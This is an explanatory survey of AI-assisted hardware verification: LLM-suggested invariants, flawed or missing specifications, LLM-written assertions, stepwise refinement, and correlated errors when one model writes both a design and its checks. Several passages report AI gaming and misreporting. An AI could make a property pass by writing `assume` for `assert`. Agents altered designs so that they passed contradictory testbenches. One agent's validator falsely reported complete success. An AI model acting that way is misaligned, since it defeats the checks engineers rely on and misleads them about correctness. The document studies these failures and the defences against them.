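In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to suggest lemmas for 94 small tasks, each with a true property that simple induction could not prove. One of the designs was an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two units may use a shared resource. The property was that if unit 1 is waiting while unit 0 has its turn, unit 1 gets the next turn. Induction fails because it considers a state the circuit can never reach, in which both units have a turn at once. The models suggested the lemma that rules out this state, and induction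 then proved the property.

For 82 of the 94 tasks (87%), at least one combination of model and method succeeded. This rate slightly overstates the models' ability, because the prompts included 17 of the tasks as worked examples and the models copied those answers. On the other 77 tasks, the rate was 84%. The best single combination, GPT-5 with feedback from the proof tool, solved 68 of the 94. Just over a quarter of the 1,053 lemmas it suggested failed the correctness checks.

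Systems from 2026 handle harder problems. Su and colleagues applied 222 checks from RISC-V Formal to three small processors. Conventional tools solved 146 of them within a limit of five hours per check. The CIll system, which used ChatGPT-5.2 to suggest invariants, proved 43 of the remaining 76, though one proof finished after the time limit. This completed the checks for two of the processors, but the checks don't cover real multiplication and division, which the benchmark replaces with simpler operations. CIll proved none of the 33 open checks for the third processor, SERV, which handles numbers one bit at a time, so even an addition takes dozens of cycles.

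Fan and colleagues put a language model inside IC3. In one example, the task was to prove that two copies of a controller finish at the same time even when some of their inputs differ. A conventional tool derived that one bit of the first copy's state was 0, which was true only in the first few cycles. The language model suggested that the two copies are always in the same state, which is true in every cycle and explains why they finish together. The system solved 10 of 14 problems within an hour each, including four that none of the three conventional tools in the comparison solved.

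The largest published test is by Ding and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA. Their system, AFRA, combines the language model GPT-6.1-sol with a commercial proof tool. The model can add bookkeeping registers that only observe the design, for example to record the order in which packets arrive. AFRA also searches for spurious loops, like the counter that waits at 6, and shows them to the model so that it can suggest an invariant that rules them out. Without this search, the model receives many counterexamples, most of which don't point to the cause. In one processor, 57 suggested invariants held only as a group, so if one was missing, all the others failed.

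Ding and colleagues tested AFRA on 587 difficult properties from 13 families of designs, with up to 118,900 lines of RTL. Averaged across the families, AFRA proved 80.5% of the properties, compared with 36.4% for the same model in an ordinary coding agent and 3.2% for the commercial proof tool without AI. AFRA proved about 64% of all 587 properties, a lower share because it proved only about half of those in the largest family. Its advantage over the ordinary agent also varied a good deal and was small on CVA6, an open-source processor, where AFRA proved 57.1% of the properties and the agent proved 53.2%.

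Still, this is a big step beyond the small examples of 2025. For the industrial designs where AFRA proved everything, the proof tool checked the finished proofs in 2 to 21 minutes. On its own, the tool had found no complete proof in 12 hours. Engineers can therefore repeat the proofs after every design change, which would be especially useful with AI systems that produce new versions within hours.

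### Why a bad suggestion is mostly harmless

AFRA's proofs for part of a processor's interconnect needed an average of 994 invariants. Engineers don't have to read them all, because the tool proves each one. *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) describes a similar system that uses its language model as a guide "rather than a trusted proof oracle".

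A badly chosen invariant can waste hours but can't produce a false proof, as with ReVEAL's guesses about a multiplier's architecture. A false invariant has no correct proof, because some reachable state violates it. A true one may be useless or too hard to prove, which can leave the engineers without an answer.

The tool can assume all the invariants while proving each one without circular reasoning, because it assumes them in one cycle and proves that they hold in the next. It also checks that they all hold at the start. If an invariant ever failed, there would be a first cycle in which this happened. That cycle would come after the start, and all the invariants would have held in the cycle before it. But the tool has proved that they would then all hold in this cycle too, so no invariant can ever fail.

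Proving a property over every reachable state only works if the AI can't change the tool's assumptions. In SystemVerilog, `assert` marks a statement to prove and `assume` marks one to accept without proof, so an AI that wrote `assume` instead of `assert` could make a false property pass. Su and colleagues count any run as a failure if the model adds an assumption or edits the design. Ding and colleagues take only the file of suggested assertions from the model, check it for extra assumptions, and run the final proof on a fresh copy of the design.

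Engineers still have to trust their assumptions about the inputs, and they have to trust the proof tool unless a separate program checks its proofs. They also have to choose properties that matter, because a broken counter that always stayed at 0 would still satisfy the property that it never reaches 7.

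## Writing the specification and deriving a design from it

A proof tool can prove that a circuit has a property, but not that the property is one anyone wanted. This is true whether engineers compare the design with a trusted circuit, a C program or a list of assertions. Reddi and Tschand ask who verifies the specification, and conclude that formal verification moves the need for expertise from writing correct designs to writing correct specifications.

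They give the example of two processors that share memory. If one writes to an address and the other then reads it, the read must return the value written. Even this simple rule is incomplete, because the two processors may run on different clocks, another device may write to memory at the same moment, or the address may lie in a region where the rule isn't supposed to apply.

### Wrong, missing and empty properties

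The assertion that a response must come 1 to 16 cycles after every request can go wrong in three ways. If the customer wanted a response within 8 cycles, the property is wrong, and a circuit that takes 12 will pass. If 16 is right but nobody wrote that a response may only follow a request, a property is missing, and a circuit that sends responses all the time will pass. And if a wiring fault holds the request signal at 0, no request can occur, so the assertion can never fail, and the tool reports what engineers call a vacuous proof.

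Engineers usually notice a property that is too strict, because the tool returns a counterexample that someone investigates. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) gives a small example in which the code sets x to y if a is 1, and otherwise to z if b is 1. An assertion that x becomes z whenever b is 1 omits the condition that a is 0, so it can fail on the correct circuit when a and b are both 1.

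If a property is too loose, a faulty design can satisfy it without any warning. Reddi and Tschand's course material, for example, includes an assertion meant to show that a queue never overflows. It requires that whenever the queue is full and something tries to write to it, the queue's counter equals its capacity. A faulty queue could satisfy this assertion and still lose data by accepting the write, overwriting its oldest entry and leaving the counter at capacity.

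Empty properties are the easiest to catch. *Verify the Verifier* (Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof only if the tool can also reach a state where the assertion's precondition holds, such as a state with a request. This check doesn't help with an assertion that has no precondition. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) gives an example written by a language model, which requires the clock to have a known value at each of its own rising edges. A tool may well prove this assertion, but the proof would show almost nothing about the design.

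Missing properties are harder to find because there is nothing to inspect. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues studied the test environments of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The checker for one block, which switches an output on and off at a chosen rate, ignores every pulse with an unexpected period, so it can never report a wrong period. The researchers planted 564 bugs in four OpenTitan blocks and found 68 that changed the outputs during the tests but still passed the tests. They then had a language model compare recordings of the signals with the written specification. This comparison revealed the effects of 55 of the 68 bugs, and for 41 of them the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty design and held on the original.

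That method works only if the specification states the requirement somewhere. If the specification also omits the requirement, no comparison with the specification can reveal the bug.

### Processors that met their specification and leaked data

Researchers disclosed the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre in January 2018. Reddi and Tschand write that the flaws affected billions of processors and arose from a specification that didn't account for security.

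An instruction-set specification defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. It mostly leaves open how long an instruction takes, so that the same programs can run on a cheap, slow processor and an expensive, fast one. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on its way from memory, a fast processor saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, and the registers and memory end up exactly as the specification requires. But any data it fetched in the meantime can stay in the cache, which makes a later read of that data faster.

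That difference in time can reveal a secret. Suppose the discarded instructions read a secret byte and use it to choose which of 256 table entries to fetch. The processor throws away the byte, but the chosen entry is now in the cache. An attacker can work out the byte by timing a read of each entry and seeing which is fastest. Spectre tricks another program into running such instructions while the processor is following a wrong prediction. Meltdown exploited processors that let a program briefly compute with protected system memory before blocking the access.

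A proof that such a processor followed its instruction set would have been correct. Arm's assertions about ADD, for example, check the value in the destination register, and the leak doesn't change that value. Engineers could have written the missing property, which would compare two copies of the processor running the same program with different secrets and require that nobody can distinguish them by timing. The proof about two copies of a controller that must finish together has the same form. But someone has to think of timing first, and a chip has other physical effects, such as power consumption, that may also reveal data.

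### Complete sets of properties

Engineers can check whether a set of properties leaves any behaviour unspecified. The set is complete if any two designs that satisfy it give the same outputs whenever they receive the same inputs.

"The count is never 7" is far from complete for the three-bit counter, since a counter stuck at 0 satisfies it too. These statements are complete:

- The count starts at 0.
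- After a reset or a count of 5, the next count is 0.
- After any other count, the next count is one higher.

If a set of properties fixes a counter's starting value and determines each later value from the one before it, any two counters that satisfy the set always agree. At the other extreme, *Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* (2020) points out that every circuit satisfies a property that is always true.

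A tool can check completeness before a design exists. Let P(i, o) mean that outputs o satisfy all the properties for inputs i. The tool looks for inputs and two sets of outputs such that

P(i, o) AND P(i, o′) AND o ≠ o′.

A solution is an example of behaviour that the properties leave open. For a circuit with memory, engineers can split the check into steps, as in a proof by induction. They check that the properties determine the outputs after a reset, that some property applies in every situation that can follow, and that this property determines what happens next. *New developments in the theory of Groebner bases* (2008) describes property suites organised this way, with one scenario per property, and a systematic method for ensuring that the suite covers all the intended behaviour.

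The main difficulty is writing the properties. A complete set of properties has to determine every output in every cycle, so it can grow almost as detailed as the design, and for the counter it is longer than the code. Engineers must also decide what should happen in cases that don't matter, or tell the tool which outputs to ignore and when. Checking the properties can also take a lot of computation. *An Integrated Design and Verification Methodology for Reconfigurable Multimedia Systems* (2007) reports that the growing number of states limited earlier methods. Its tool combines proof with simulation to estimate how much behaviour the properties cover, and the designer adds properties until the tool finds no more gaps.

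Other approaches aim only to examine every part of the design. *Generation Of A Complete Set Of Properties* derives properties from different parts of the circuit's own logic. If a property doesn't follow from the specification, either the specification has a gap or the circuit does something nobody asked for. *On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification* (2020) generates deliberately false properties about each part and uses them to produce tests.

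A complete set of properties can still be wrong, because it may determine the wrong output. A complete cycle-by-cycle description of a processor with the Spectre flaw would have included the delays that reveal secret data, so the processor would have passed verification against it.

### Assertions written by language models

Language models can write assertions much faster than engineers, but the published success rates measure different things. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between whether an assertion has valid syntax, whether it has the right meaning, and whether it uses the right signals and clock cycles. Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle*, cite AssertLLM, a 2025 system that got 89% of its assertions right in structure and function. Zheng and colleagues caution that AssertLLM's benchmark judges assertions by whether they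 hold on a design assumed to be free of bugs, which is only indirect evidence that they match the specification.

In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether generated assertions had the right meaning. They gave models a precise description of one assertion at a time and used a tool to check whether the model's version and the original implied each other. For the simplest assertions, a small model they had trained for the task produced valid syntax in 99.6% of attempts, and 96.9% of the valid assertions had the right meaning. For the most deeply nested assertions, those figures fell to 74.2% and 62.1%, so only about 46% of all attempts were both valid and right. Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, got the meaning right in about 45% of its valid assertions at that depth. The descriptions already spelled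 out the trigger, response and timing, which a real specification often doesn't.

Some papers use "correct" more loosely. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) reports 93.7% syntax correctness and 82.0% functional correctness for its system, ProofLoop. An assertion counts as functionally correct if the proof tool can prove it on the given design. When the tool finds a counterexample, the language model revises the assertion. If the design is faulty, this process may produce an assertion that describes the fault.

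Imperial and Zheng estimated how often a proved assertion disagrees with the specification. They took 152 assertions that a tool had proved on reference designs and used a language model to compare each with the written specification. The model classified 55 as following from the specification, 46 as contradicting it, and 51 as not settled by it. The count of 46 is only a rough estimate because the model was unreliable. Of the 78 assertions it approved in the whole experiment, 23 failed on reference designs that the researchers took to be correct.

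An assertion can also be true but useless for finding bugs. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write assertions for 83 open-source designs from the specifications alone. They kept the assertions that a tool could prove on the correct design, then tested them on 20 versions of each design, each with one planted bug. The table gives average results per run for four of the models.

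| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved on the correct design | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 9.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.2% | 5 of 13 | 5.1% |

Merging the assertions from three runs raised the best result to 18.5%. All these models are now well behind the best models available, and newer ones would probably catch more. But a team that checked only syntax and proofs would have thought GPT-5.2's assertions quite good, even though they missed nine out of ten bugs.

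Wu and colleagues also tried giving a model the faulty RTL along with the specification. This helped on some designs, but on larger ones, such as a microcontroller, the model caught fewer bugs, apparently because it followed the faulty code instead of the specification.

Assertions that describe a design's existing behavior can be useful if engineers already trust the design. In *Will AI mess my RTL?*, Homs, Palomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately treat an existing module as correct and have a language model write assertions that describe it. If an AI later edits the module, a failed assertion shows which behavior changed. For a new AI-written module, the assertions would describe whatever the module already does, so passing them would not show that it is correct.

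Jha, Hassan and colleagues note in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Verification, Testing, and Design* that most research has concentrated on correctness, while the consistency and completeness of the results need more work.

### Deriving a circuit from a contract

Engineers can derive a design from its specification in small steps, with a proof for each, instead of writing the design first and then looking for properties to check. Computer scientists have studied this method, called stepwise refinement, since the 1970s, but hardware engineers have rarely used it because a person had to guide every step. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) uses a language model to guide the steps.

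The model first translates a written request into a contract, a formal statement of what the circuit must do. The contract is written in a subset of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. It lists the signals the circuit may change and what must be true when the circuit starts, while it runs, and when it finishes, if it does. It can also state assumptions about the circuit's environment.

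Software checks the contract's syntax, and Dafny checks that its clauses don't contradict each other and that they constrain every output and register. A language model translates the contract back into ordinary language and compares the result with the request. An engineer can then read and amend the contract. Each clause has a label that refers to the requirement it came from.

The system next replaces the contract with more and more concrete versions until only code remains:

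contract ⊑ version 1 ⊑ version 2 ⊑ … ⊑ code.

The symbol ⊑ means that the version on its left permits everything the version on its right can do. Each step may remove options but can't add new behaviour, so the code can do only what the contract permits.

The steps follow a library of 26 basic rules, called laws. Each law has a blank for a design decision, a list of conditions that the decision must meet, and a fixed change to make to the program. The language model fills in the blank. Dafny then tries to prove the conditions, and the software makes the change only if the proof succeeds. If every option at one step fails, the system goes back to an earlier step and tries a different decision there. As with suggested invariants, a bad decision wastes time but can't produce a design that violates the contract.

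Li and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers, the largest number that divides both. The numbers start in two 8-bit registers, a and b. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of a and b stay the same throughout the computation. When the registers become equal, their shared value is the answer, because the greatest common divisor of a number and itself is that number. The contract doesn't specify which steps the circuit should take to make the registers equal.

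The language model first chooses a single-process circuit and proposes the contract's condition as the invariant. The system then only has to design one clock cycle that preserves the invariant. The invariant alone doesn't determine the next values of a and b, so the system prompts the model for another decision.

The model proposes three cases, in which a is larger, b is larger or the two are equal, and Dafny confirms that these cover every possibility. For the case where a is larger, the model proposes replacing a with a − b. Dafny proves that this leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged. Any number that divides both a and b also divides a − b, and any number that divides both a − b and b also divides a. The second case works the same way, and in the third the circuit does nothing. In SystemVerilog, the result amounts to this:

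`if (a > b) a <= a - b; else if (a < b) b <= b - a;`

Starting from 12 and 18, the circuit finishes in two cycles.

| Cycle | a | b | Greatest common divisor | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last column shows why the circuit must finish. The sum a + b falls in every cycle until the registers are equal, and a positive whole number can't fall forever. The model proposes this sum as a measure of progress, and Dafny checks that it falls. Li and colleagues also describe a failed attempt in which the model requires the sum to fall in every cycle. Dafny finds this impossible when a and b are already equal, so the system backtracks, and the model separates the three cases first.

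To keep the example short, the researchers proved separately that the circuit finishes and left that requirement out of the contract. The contract alone therefore illustrates a missing property. A circuit that never changed either register would satisfy the contract, since the greatest common divisor would stay the same. Dafny's check for unconstrained registers might not catch this, because the contract does constrain both. A reviewer would have to notice that the contract never requires the circuit to reach an answer.

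The system records every decision and its proof. An engineer who wonders why the RTL subtracts b from a can trace that line of code back to the model's proposal, the law the system applied, the contract clause and the sentence in the request.

### Results on 210 benchmark problems

Li and colleagues tested the system on three public sets of small design tasks. They found that 26 tasks had faulty tests or unclear requirements and counted those separately, which left 210 sound tasks. The numbers below are for methods that ran without access to the official tests.

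| Method | Passed with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Passed with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model once for the code | 198 | 200 |
| MAGE, a system of AI agents that writes and runs its own tests | 203 | 202 |
| Stepwise refinement | 202 | 201 |

Refinement therefore made little difference to how many designs passed. Its advantage is that each finished design comes with a proof that it satisfies its contract. A proven design can still fail if its contract misstates the request. Two failures occurred because the system doesn't support storage that responds to a signal's level instead of a clock edge.

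The proofs took fairly little computation. Across all the problems, refinement used 6 times as many tokens as a single request with Flash and 13 times as many with Argon, but fewer than MAGE. Dafny accounted for only 4% of the combined running time of the models and proofs with Flash, and 13% with Argon. The derivations used 11 larger laws that each combine a common sequence of laws. Without these, they took 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much Dafny time.

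These tasks are too small and too familiar to show whether refinement could produce a whole processor. The researchers suspect the plain models did so well partly because their training data contained the benchmarks. The system also handles only one clock at a time, so engineers must split designs that use several, and it doesn't yet try to make circuits fast or small. Engineers still have to trust the laws, Dafny and the program that translates the result into RTL. Above all, they have to check that the contract states what they want.

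### Assertions that can change along the way

In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL*, Tan, Meng and Lyu (2026) use formal statements more loosely. They first measured how much an ordinary request leaves unspecified. They had a language model write ten designs from the same request for each of five difficult benchmark tasks. For each task, the ten designs behaved in four to nine different ways, and at most six passed the official tests.

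Their system prompts the model to write assertions before any RTL, then translates them into plain sentences and adds those to the request. For a divider, for example, it adds the requirement that the remainder be smaller than the divisor, which the original request had left out. With the longer requests, each set of ten designs showed only one to three distinct behaviours, and five to ten of the designs passed.

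The system then checks every design against the assertions with a proof tool. After a failure, a language model uses the counterexample to decide whether to change the RTL, the request or the assertion. After one round of this, all ten designs for each task behaved identically and passed. In the divider, an added sentence about matching the widths of two numbers had led the model to use only the top half of one of them. The check exposed the error, and the system reworded the requirement.

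Pass rates were much lower on harder tasks. On 38 tasks from the OR1200, an open-source processor, the share of GPT-5.4's designs that passed rose from 31.6% to 45.9% with the longer requests and to 62.6% after the check. Some assertions were also faulty. In a test with a different model, the proof tool accepted the syntax of 91.0% of the assertions for the OR1200, and 88.8% of the usable ones had a precondition that came true at least once.

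Tan and colleagues' method is easier to adopt than refinement because it works with ordinary RTL generators, but its proofs provide weaker assurance. The refinement system keeps the contract fixed while the model derives the design, whereas here the model may rewrite an assertion that its design has failed. Sometimes the assertion is wrong, but if the design is at fault, the rewrite can remove a correct requirement. Agreement among ten designs is also weak evidence that they are correct, because all ten follow the same added sentences and will share any mistake in them. Tan and colleagues therefore judged the final designs by the benchmarks' own tests and reference circuits.

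### Reading a contract instead of a design

A contract's reviewer must decide whether each clause is right and whether any is missing. Reviewing the contract instead of the code saves no effort for the greatest-common-divisor circuit, because the code is only two lines long. It saves a lot for one of PrefixRL's adders, because a single equation covers any arrangement of gates. It saves the most when a circuit is complicated because it has to be fast or small, and the least when the required behaviour is itself complicated.

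Much of a real chip falls into the second group. The documentation for the four OpenTitan blocks in Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues' study runs from 424 to 2,076 lines per block, and Arm's architecture manuals can be far longer. A contract that covered all of that would be too long to read with equal care throughout, and reviewers would go back to skimming.

Splitting the contract can help. In the refinement system, the language model may propose a smaller module with its own contract, and Dafny proves that the parts together satisfy the top-level contract. People then need to read only the top-level contract, but it still has to include everything that users rely on, which for a processor means most of the manual.

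Reddi and Tschand raise the objection that anyone who can judge whether an AI-written assertion captures the intention could probably have written it. They add that reviewing assertions still takes expertise, but perhaps less than writing them. That seems right, because many engineers who would struggle to write a precise statement about timing can recognise a wrong result, and proof tools are good at producing examples. An engineer could ask for a circuit that satisfies the greatest-common-divisor contract but never finishes, and the tool could return one that does nothing. The engineer would still have to think of that query, though a completeness check could run it automatically.

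Recent work on software has the same limit. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote more than 87,000 lines of Rust for programs that check the answers of automatic solvers, along with nearly 45,000 lines for a proof assistant. People no longer have to trust the agents' code or reports, but they still have to trust the specifications, the proof tools and a few other programs. One agent's validator reported complete success even though its formal definitions allowed a false proof.

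Li and colleagues designed their contracts for easy review, with short clauses in a notation that verification engineers already know. They did not test how many mistakes engineers find in such a contract, or whether engineers find more there than in the RTL.

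## When the same AI writes the design and its checks

A proof that a circuit satisfies its assertions can't reveal a mistake that the circuit and the assertions share. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for "a counter that counts five cycles and starts again". The engineer wants the values 0 to 4, but the AI takes the request to mean 0 to 5. It writes RTL for a counter that returns to 0 after 5, then an assertion that 0 must follow 5. A model checker proves the assertion for every reachable state, but the counter repeats every six cycles instead of every five.

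Reddi and Tschand call this the circular verification problem. The proof tool has worked correctly, but it has only shown that the design matches checks based on the same reading of the request.

Chip companies traditionally reduce this risk by having separate teams write the design and its checks. If a verification engineer had expected five values, the proof tool would have returned a counterexample, and someone would have asked the customer which reading was right. When one AI writes both the design and its checks, that disagreement may never arise.

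A single model can also make different mistakes in the design and the test. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a design and its testbench but put the wrong 64-bit expected value in the testbench, and corrected it only in the fourth version. Mistakes like this waste time, but they make a test fail, so someone investigates.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, about one fault in 10,000 gets past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second check catches nothing that the first missed, and 100 faults in 10,000 get through.

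Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the cases in between. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. For two checks that each miss 1%, the formula gives these results:

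| Correlation between misses | Faults that both checks miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair 11 times worse than an independent pair.

Correlation between two checks' misses matters more when the checks are accurate. If each check missed 20% of faults and the correlation were 0.25, both would miss 8% of faults, and half of that overlap would occur even if their misses were independent. If each missed 1%, with the same correlation, only about 4% of the overlap would occur by chance. A team with two accurate checks can therefore eliminate a larger share of the joint misses by making the checks more different.

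### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Safety engineers once hoped that these versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

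Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the 241 results from each test with those of a trusted program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

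About half of the faults involved more than one program, often from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

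Programmers can share errors without copying each other, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose each program fails on one input in 10,000, but all the failures fall within a difficult 1% of inputs, where each program fails one time in 100. If two programs fail independently within this group, they will both fail on one input in a million, rather than the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

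The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million-test run. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

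The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues also compared 158 pairs of faulty programs written by different agent systems and found that 87 pairs failed exactly the same tests.

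Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. But if two programs in a group of three make the same circle mistake, they outvote the correct one.

### Shared errors across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

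A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a more popular wrong answer often won the vote.

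*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the same problem in nine models that grade text. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Any method that picks one of the models' answers will also fail on those problems. All 67 models in the largest group failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, and a similar test on code gave 7.9%. The mathematics figure represents only 17 problems, and some of those may have faulty answer keys, which would make every correct model look wrong. Newer models would fail on fewer problems, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the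 remaining errors may be more alike.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families prevents shared errors. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, and for this comparison they read the judgments from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the internal activity another way, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

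The gain was small partly because these models made many errors, so much of the overlap was due to chance. If two checks each missed 1% of faults, the same drop in correlation would reduce the share of faults that both miss from 0.37% to 0.27%. That is worthwhile, but still about 27 times the rate for independent checks.

None of these experiments used RTL. Shared errors may be even more common in RTL code, because public RTL is scarcer than public software and models probably learn from many of the same examples.

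### Tests written after the code

A model also writes worse tests if it has already seen the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty Python programs written by five language models and had the models write tests for them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was in the conversation, and about 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

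Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find and counted a fault as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The models were small or inexpensive, so the size of the effect may be different for the best current systems.

When a model was given the task description along with the code, its tests caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than when it was given the code alone, which suggests that the model mostly followed the code. Prompting it to reason step by step or check its own tests did not make up the difference. Coverage figures would not have revealed the problem either, since line coverage averaged between 95% and 99% in both arrangements.

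Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that, in hardware, assertions written before the RTL are more independent than those written afterwards, which may copy its errors. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that applies this idea by writing its testbench from the specification alone.

Writing the tests in a fresh session takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it. But this only keeps the design's mistakes from influencing the tests. The same model may still misread a requirement such as "counts five cycles" the same way in both sessions.

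*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes CorrectBench, which checks a testbench using several imperfect designs that a language model writes from the specification. The system looks for inconsistencies in the testbench's verdicts on these designs and has the model revise the suspicious parts of the testbench. About 70% of its testbenches passed evaluation, compared with 52% for an earlier system, AutoBench. The method should work well when the designs contain different mistakes. If most of them reflect the same misreading of the specification, it could reject a correct testbench or even revise it to match the misreading.

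### Benchmarks that contradict their own requests

The final tests can also be wrong. Li and colleagues set aside 26 defective benchmark problems when they tested stepwise refinement. Nine had unreliable tests, some of which rejected the benchmark's own reference design. Eight had ambiguous requests and tests that accepted only one interpretation. In the other nine, the request described one behaviour and the tests checked for another.

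Suppose the user requests a counter that starts at 0, but the testbench checks that it starts at 1. Only a design that departs from the request can pass. An agent that can run the testbench sees its design fail, then changes the starting value so that it passes. It doesn't have to intend any harm, because its task is to make the tests pass.

The table shows how many problems each method passed. In each cell, the first number is for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the second for Gemini 4 Argon. ACE-RTL, like MAGE, is a system of AI agents that revises its designs after failed tests.

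| Method | Use of the final testbench during design | Sound problems passed (of 210) | Contradictory problems passed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | None | 198 / 200 | 0 / 1 |
| MAGE | None | 203 / 202 | 0 / 1 |
| MAGE | Feedback from tests | 209 / 210 | 6 / 8 |
| ACE-RTL | Feedback from tests | 209 / 210 | 4 / 8 |
| Stepwise refinement | None | 202 / 201 | 0 / 0 |
| Stepwise refinement | Requests amended to match tests | 205 / 204 | 6 / 6 |

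Access to the testbench helped MAGE pass six to eight more sound problems, probably by letting it fix real mistakes, but it also let MAGE pass most of the contradictory ones. A benchmark score counts both as successes, so someone who sees only the score can't tell how much of an improvement comes from better designs.

Stepwise refinement passed none of the contradictory problems when it worked from the original requests, because every finished design had to satisfy a contract based on the request. Li and colleagues then added to each request the behaviour that its tests required, and let the tests override the original wording. With these changes, their system passed six of the nine problems with each model, and they acknowledge that it too had overfitted to the tests. Its proofs were still valid, but they showed that the designs satisfied contracts based on the changed requests, not the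 original ones.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding the final tests from the AI has the most direct evidence in hardware. It reduced the number of contradictory problems that MAGE passed from six to zero with one model and from eight to one with the other. But hidden tests can be weak. *NotSoTiny* (2025) examined the testbenches of open-source hardware projects and found that the median project had only one assertion. For some projects, 95 to 97% of the valid Verilog written by AI passed the tests. Planting faults in a design can show whether its tests are this weak. Hidden tests also become less useful if engineers keep telling the AI which ones failed.

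Researchers have measured the use of different models most often, with mixed results. A second model can catch another model's accidental mistakes, but it is much less reliable at catching a misreading that both models share. Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An engineer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the counter has five values" and "the counter does not have five values". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But two models that consistently misread the request will not contradict themselves, so this check misses shared misreadings, which matter most here.

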